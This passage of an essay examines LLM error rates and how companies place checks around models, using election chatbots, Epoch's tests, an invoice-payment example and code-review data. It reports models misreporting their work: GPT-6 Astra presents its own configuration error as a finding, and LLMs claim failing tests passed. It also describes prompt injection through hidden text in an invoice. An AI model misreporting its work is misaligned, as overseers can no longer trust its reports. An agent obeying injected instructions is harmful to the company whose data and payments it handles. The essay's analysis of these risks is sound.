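Error rates depended more on the product than on the question. On voting questions, Claude was wrong or outdated one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. McQue's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026), a report for NPR, says Anthropic objected that part of the test used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive, and the nonprofit replied that the web version gave comparable results. Nix (2026) wrote in *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* that an earlier study found nearly a third of chatbots' voting answers "incomplete or outdated", but that standard is stricter because it counts incomplete answers.

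These products cited sources, and the whole study collected 1,571,181 citations, about ten per answer, so attaching links clearly doesn't guarantee a correct answer. Refusals don't seem to match the difficulty of the questions very closely either. Gardner reports that 32% of Spanish voting questions produced a refusal, an error message or no answer, against 14% for the same questions in English, although the voting rules are the same in both languages. The models may have been less reliable in Spanish, which would justify more refusals, but the figures combine refusals with technical failures and can't show whether the missing answers would have been wrong.

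### Tasks without an easy test

Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, tried models on its own staff's work, such as designing charts and planning research. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements for a human employee. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) call that "still a failed task", because someone would have to find and fix each fault.

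One of those faults bears directly on Evans's claim about self-knowledge. GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but set their token limit too low, so 22% of runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models, although its own mistake had caused them.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch tested six newer models in its next round, in November, and none met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. The models also tended to prefer their own output to better human work, which makes them poorly suited to checking themselves. But Epoch had already dropped one chart-making task from its October test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right first time, and Epoch now partly automates that step. As with the table of 50 figures, improvements are hard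 to use on a particular task until models pass the threshold for it, and then they become useful quite quickly.

The tasks that pass first seem to be those whose results are easy to test. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see "a growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but when they had leading agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected the papers. An agent can use a test suite to correct its work hundreds of times during a programming job, while a research paper may not get a serious check until a reviewer reads it at the end.

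In a February 2026 interview, Ben Thompson of Stratechery asked Evans whether the industry was extrapolating too much from code, which either runs or doesn't. Evans agreed, and said that other work needs more tooling as mistakes become harder to see.

In the same interview, Evans said that LLMs also lack knowledge that isn't in the public text they learned from. Examples are the contents of a company's Salesforce account, Amazon's sales records, and the reason someone made a particular slide. But he also saw that LLMs could make connections that a company's own data doesn't show. Amazon's data shows that people who buy packing tape also buy bubble wrap, while an LLM could infer that the customer is moving home and might want light bulbs and smoke alarms.

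This mostly adds to his earlier argument. A perfectly calibrated model without last quarter's sales figures could only decline to give them, and a larger model trained on the same public text would lack them too. The remedy is to give the model the right records, where they exist. Many of the conversations that explain a company's decisions have never been written down, though Evans thought automatic note-taking might begin to change that.

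## Where companies should put the model and the checks

A company that gives a model the right records still has to decide what the model may do with them. In *Are better models better?*, Evans describes two designs. Most startups that automated office work for big companies in January 2025 were putting the LLM inside ordinary software, which calls the model for one narrow step and controls its inputs and outputs. Evans compares this to harnessing a horse with blinkers and reins. The other design puts the LLM in charge. The LLM works out what needs doing and chooses which queries to run in other programs, such as SAP, which many large companies use for accounts and purchasing.

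In May 2025, Evans asked on a slide whether the model should go at the top of the stack or the bottom, and he was still asking a year later. Putting the model in a harness makes the result predictable, but to Evans it felt like "using the new thing to do the old things".

### One invoice, two designs

Suppose a supplier bills a company for 48 air filters at $85 each plus 10% tax, for a total of $4,488. The supplier offers a 2% discount for payment within ten days.

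In the first design, ordinary software receives the PDF and asks the model to extract the supplier, the order number, the date, the quantity, the price and the total. The software then multiplies 48 by 85, adds the tax and compares the result with the total. It looks up the order in SAP, confirms that the warehouse received 48 filters, and takes the supplier's bank details from SAP, never from the invoice. If everything matches, it schedules the payment. Otherwise it sends the invoice to a clerk.

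If the model misreads the total as $4,438, the multiplication exposes the mistake and the clerk spends a couple of minutes fixing it. A misread date is harder to catch. The supplier writes 3 April as 03/04, and the model reads it as 4 March. Both are valid dates in the past, so the software treats the discount as expired and pays in full. The company loses about $90. The supplier might notice but has little reason to complain. If someone at the company finds the mistake, a programmer can add a rule about how this supplier writes dates, which will apply to every later invoice.

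In the second design, an employee tells an agent to pay the week's invoices. The agent opens the mailbox, reads the PDF, searches SAP for the supplier, decides whether the order and the delivery match, and creates the payment. Suppose SAP lists two suppliers with similar names and the agent picks the wrong one. SAP then pays exactly $4,488 to the wrong company. Evans suggests the user could perhaps see and validate what the model is doing, but an employee looking at a list of queries would have to know which supplier was right. Otherwise the company discovers the mistake when the real supplier asks for its money, and may have to pay twice while it tries to recover the first payment.

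The invoice could also be an attack. In *Some thoughts on LLMs and Software Development*, the software developer Fowler (2025) repeats Willison's warning about agents that can access private data, are exposed to untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world. An attacker can hide instructions in tiny white text on a white page, and the LLM may follow them. An agent that reads strangers' invoices, searches the company's accounts and sends emails meets all three conditions.

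The second design is still attractive because it could help with invoices that don't match. If only 40 filters arrived, the first design can only pass the problem to a clerk, unless a programmer has written a rule for short deliveries. An agent could find the delivery note, see that eight filters are on back order, and draft an email offering to pay $3,740 now.

The important difference is whether a programmer or the model determines when a check happens. In the first design, a programmer fixed the order of steps, so the software compares every invoice with the delivery record. In the second, the comparison happens only if the model triggers it. But the company can also set up SAP to block any payment that lacks a matching order and delivery, whoever requests it. The model can then run the job but can't skip that check, so Evans's choice between top and bottom is less stark than it sounds.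 The company has to decide which rules the model can't override, and it can do that in either design.

### Why cheap code doesn't settle it

In *AI, tools and transformation* (September 2026), Evans argued that companies still need this planning even though an employee could now ask an LLM to write an invoice tool in an afternoon. He thinks the opposite view misunderstands where companies' software comes from. He places work on a range from improvised to institutionalised. People handle one-off questions and odd cases by improvising with spreadsheets, email and shared folders. Once many people do a task the same way all the time, with "revenue and risk attached to it", the company has to institutionalise it, which requires "audit, security, maintenance and accountability".

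Evans uses recruitment as an example. PwC hires 3,000 to 4,000 graduates a year and manages them with dedicated software, while a firm that hires five or ten can use email and Google Sheets. A small team inside PwC might also use Google Sheets because the official system is too inflexible. Evans expects AI to change the point at which a firm outgrows its spreadsheet, but he expects firms will still reach it.

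The invoice tool shows why his four requirements still apply when code is easy to write. An auditor may ask who approved a payment last March, so the tool needs to keep a record. Someone has to decide who can change a supplier's bank details. Tax rates and invoice layouts change, possibly after the employee who made the tool has left. And when the company pays the wrong supplier, a particular person has to be responsible for fixing the mistake. An LLM can write code for the record and the permissions, but it can't give itself the authority to decide who may approve payments. Companies will also have more tools when code is easier to write, and each tool needs an owner.

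Evans adds that most people don't notice which of their tasks a tool could do, and that a person who does can't change everyone else's work. A new way of handling accounts payable might affect 500 people in five departments. He recalls that companies gave everybody a PC and the Lotus spreadsheet in the 1980s, but that wasn't how they transformed invoice processing.

Companies are building more software for themselves. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports on a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in May and June. Of those whose organizations regularly use AI, 32% said they had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because they could build it with coding agents. This fits Evans's moving threshold, but the survey can't show whether anyone will still maintain those tools in three years. The findings on productivity and profit support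 him more directly. About 80% of respondents who use AI at work said it had improved their own productivity, while 37% said it had contributed anything to their organization's operating profit, roughly the same as in 2025.

### What companies report about errors and checking

In December 2024, Bain asked 199 people at US companies for their top three reasons to delay LLM projects, in a survey that Evans reproduced in May 2025. Security and privacy came first with 44%, followed by a lack of expertise with 42% and concerns about quality and accuracy with 39%, according to Consulting.us' *Gen AI adoption continues rapid pace, Bain report finds* (2025). Evans labels the last category "error rates", which is narrower than Bain's wording because "quality" could also cover a draft that is accurate but dull.

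Bain's *Survey* noted that worries about accuracy were beginning to ease. Bain's *Executive Survey*, which had 197 respondents in the third quarter of 2025, found that they had eased a little further, while worries about security had grown. Respondents who used agents to automate whole workflows were twice as likely as those who used AI as an assistant to say that it had exceeded their goals. That favors putting the model in charge, but companies probably chose to automate the workflows where the model was already doing well.

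Errors are still common enough to cause harm, even though fewer managers worry about them. According to CX Today's *McKinsey's State Of AI*, 30% of respondents to McKinsey's 2025 survey reported a negative consequence from inaccurate AI output, the most common kind of harm reported.

Employees' own estimates suggest that checking and correcting AI output takes up much of the time AI saves. Workday, which sells personnel and finance software, surveyed 3,200 employees in November 2025. Quartz reports that 85% of them said AI saved them one to seven hours a week, and that about 37% of the saving went on correcting, clarifying or rewriting the output. In a survey from June 2026, reported in the Miami Herald's *AI is cutting hours of office work*, workers saved roughly 11 hours a week and spent more than six checking output, fixing mistakes and rerunning prompts. If those six hours haven't already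 been subtracted from the 11, they cancel more than half of the saving.

The survey figures are people's guesses about their own time, and people are poor at estimating how long a job would have taken without help. The surveys also lump together rewriting a clumsy paragraph and correcting a false number. Even so, they don't support the claim in the headline of Wilkins (2026), *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors*, that mistakes are erasing "any" productivity gains, because by Workday's figures employees keep nearly two-thirds of the time saved.

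One employee may save time by using a model while another has to check its output. In a survey of 1,150 US employees, 40% had received low-quality AI-made work in the previous month, and each case took them nearly two hours to deal with, according to Accounting Today's *37% of AI time savings eroded by need to review and revise*. A sender who counts only their own time will think the model is worth using even when the company loses time overall.

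In the most recent survey, from Gallup in November 2026, frequent users report spending less time searching and writing, but most notice no change in mental effort (Kemp, 2026, *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*). The survey doesn't measure errors. Checking may have replaced some of the effort of writing, though other explanations fit just as well.

### Twice as much code, with fewer people reading it

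Software companies record who checked what, and these records are better evidence than surveys. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. The study analysed 196,212 pull requests, or proposed code changes, by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

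The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. He and his colleagues attribute only part of this increase to AI. Their main estimate is that using AI raised a developer's output by 46%. Pull requests also got larger, so developers weren't simply splitting the same work into smaller pieces.

The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, when it should have risen if AI had filled the code with mistakes. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is good evidence against Evans's worry, at least for mistakes that cause trouble within a few weeks.

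But the company's checks had changed in the meantime. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. Because the total number of pull requests roughly tripled, these percentages imply that about nine times as many changes went without a human reviewer as before. People commented on around two-thirds more changes than they used to, but the number of pull requests grew faster.

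Developers reverse a change only after someone notices a problem, so a steady rate of reversals is less reassuring when fewer people are checking the code. He and his colleagues accept that their measures miss some defects and say they can't rule out harm to quality. The AI reviewers replacing people are also probabilistic, and they may overlook the same things as the AI that wrote the code. They aren't equivalent to the multiplication check in the invoice example, which works however the model arrived at the total.

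The company was also close to an ideal case, with unlimited AI tools and a lot of new code. In its older repositories, the gain was about 12% and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

### The check that Deloitte didn't do

Deloitte Australia had a review process and didn't follow it. The Australian government paid the firm about A$440,000 for a 237-page report, published in July 2025, on the computer system that automatically penalizes people on welfare. Chris Rudge, a health and welfare law researcher at Sydney University, found up to 20 errors in it, according to an Associated Press article in Newsday (2025). They included an invented quotation from a federal judge and a nonexistent book attributed to a law professor.

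Deloitte didn't answer when the Associated Press asked whether AI had caused the errors, but the corrected report disclosed that the firm had used an OpenAI model. In an apology letter to the department, Deloitte (2025) admitted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed on this occasion". The firm refunded just over A$97,000, or 22% of the price, according to CFO Dive. The department said the substance of the report stood and the recommendations hadn't changed.

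Rudge spotted the false book at once because he knew the professor's field and had never heard of the title. An official without that background would have had to look it up. Even so, this error was much easier to check for than a wrong judgment about the welfare system. Ordinary software could have searched a library catalogue for every title and flagged any it couldn't find, and a junior employee could have looked for the judge's words in the court's published decision. Fixed software could have made the title search compulsory, as in the first of Evans's designs, whereas Deloitte's process depended on people remembering to follow it.

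Holding the supplier accountable worked better than reviewing its report. The department had a contract with a named firm, so it knew whom to ask for a refund. It could not have sought one if a member of its own staff had asked a chatbot for the report.

### Engineers who already work with unreliable parts

Some engineers find Evans's problem fairly ordinary. Fowler pointed out in August 2025 that structural engineers build in tolerance for what they can't measure, and that process engineers expect people on a production line to be forgetful or careless sometimes. Software engineers are unusual in working with deterministic machines, and he suggested that LLMs might change that. A week earlier, Willison (2025) had quoted a blunter comment by someone writing as potatolicious, who considered an inability to deal with probabilistic components "disqualifying" in many kinds of engineering. On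 a production line, much of the job is designing systems that detect human errors, limit the damage and make them less frequent.

These engineers and Evans mostly agree on the practical question, since his horse in harness is a system of this kind. They disagree about whether an error rate is a reason to keep an LLM away from precise work or just a number to design around. To design around it, an engineer needs to know roughly how often the part fails and to have some way to detect a failure.

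A company can measure how often the model makes mistakes on invoices. If it checks 300 and finds no mistakes, it can be about 95% confident that the model gets fewer than 1% wrong, because at an error rate of 1%, all 300 would be correct only about one time in twenty (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 checks with no mistakes, which is practical for a company with 50,000 invoices a year. However, the result applies only to invoices like those in the sample, and the company has to repeat the test whenever it changes the model, which may get a new version every few months. A firm can't measure an error rate this way for a report it writes only once, because it has no set of similar reports to check.

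Detection also depends on the task. A scale can detect an underfilled bottle whatever the cause, and the multiplication can detect a misread total in the same way. Much office work has no such check. Karen Feigh, a professor of cognitive engineering whom Wilkins quotes, points out that people checking AI output can't tell in advance whether it contains a mistake, let alone where to look or what kind of mistake to look for. They can't rely on the model's own report, either. Fowler complains that he gets reports from LLMs that all the tests have passed when some have failed, and suggests that the personnel department would eventually get involved if a junior colleague kept doing this.

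For numbers, Evans suggests asking the LLM at least three times and comparing the answers. This would catch an error if the model gave three different birthdays, but not if it read 03/04 as 4 March every time when the date was 3 April.

A good reply is that companies rarely know their employees' error rates either, such as how often a clerk picks the wrong supplier. Instead, they require a second signature for large payments, have different people approve suppliers and pay them, and reconcile the accounts every month. These checks also work for an LLM. But a tired clerk may get a few invoices wrong in a morning, while a model that misreads a supplier's new layout could get all of that supplier's invoices wrong across the company before the next reconciliation.

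So the engineers are right about invoices and any other repeated task where a company can count the failures and build something to catch them. Their answer is much weaker for a one-off report or a strategic recommendation, where the company can do neither. Christian Catalini, whom Fowler quotes, makes a similar distinction when he writes that the new boundary of automation is "increasingly measurable versus non-measurable work".

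### Changing what people expect

Evans makes his own version of the engineers' objection. He connects the complaint about his elevator test, that an LLM isn't a database, with the theory of disruption, which says that an important new technology is often bad at what people valued in the previous one but does something else that turns out to matter more. Nobody should have judged the Apple II by whether it matched a mainframe's uptime, or Netscape by whether it could run Photoshop. Perhaps twenty years later people could run a bank on PCs and edit photos in a browser, but that wasn't why PCs and browsers succeeded.

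This comparison is a reasonable warning against judging LLMs by one census table. But it doesn't identify the "something else", and Evans says he doesn't think anyone has really worked it out. Plenty of failed technologies were also bad at the old job. The comparison is less helpful to a company that still wants the old job done, such as paying its suppliers the right amount.

He also thinks people's expectations could change. In February 2005, when every phone maker wanted to match the iPod, he met a Motorola vice president who talked about the iPod's tiny hard disk, which broke if someone dropped it. The vice president said people blamed themselves when this happened to an iPod, but would blame the phone maker if it happened to a phone with the same disk. Apple moved to flash memory, which survives a fall, with the iPod Nano later that year. Then it sold the iPhone, which breaks when dropped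 and needs charging every day, and people accepted both in return for what it could do. Evans asks what people might get in return if they stopped expecting computers to be right.

People learn to be careful with a phone after they drop it and see the cracked screen. They can't learn the same way from a wrong figure in a table, because nothing shows them it is wrong. Lower expectations would at least make people check more, as long as they had something to check against. In the invoice example, the company could accept that the model will misread some invoices every week and that a misread date will occasionally cost it $90. In return, its clerks would handle only the invoices that fail a check, which is probably a good trade.
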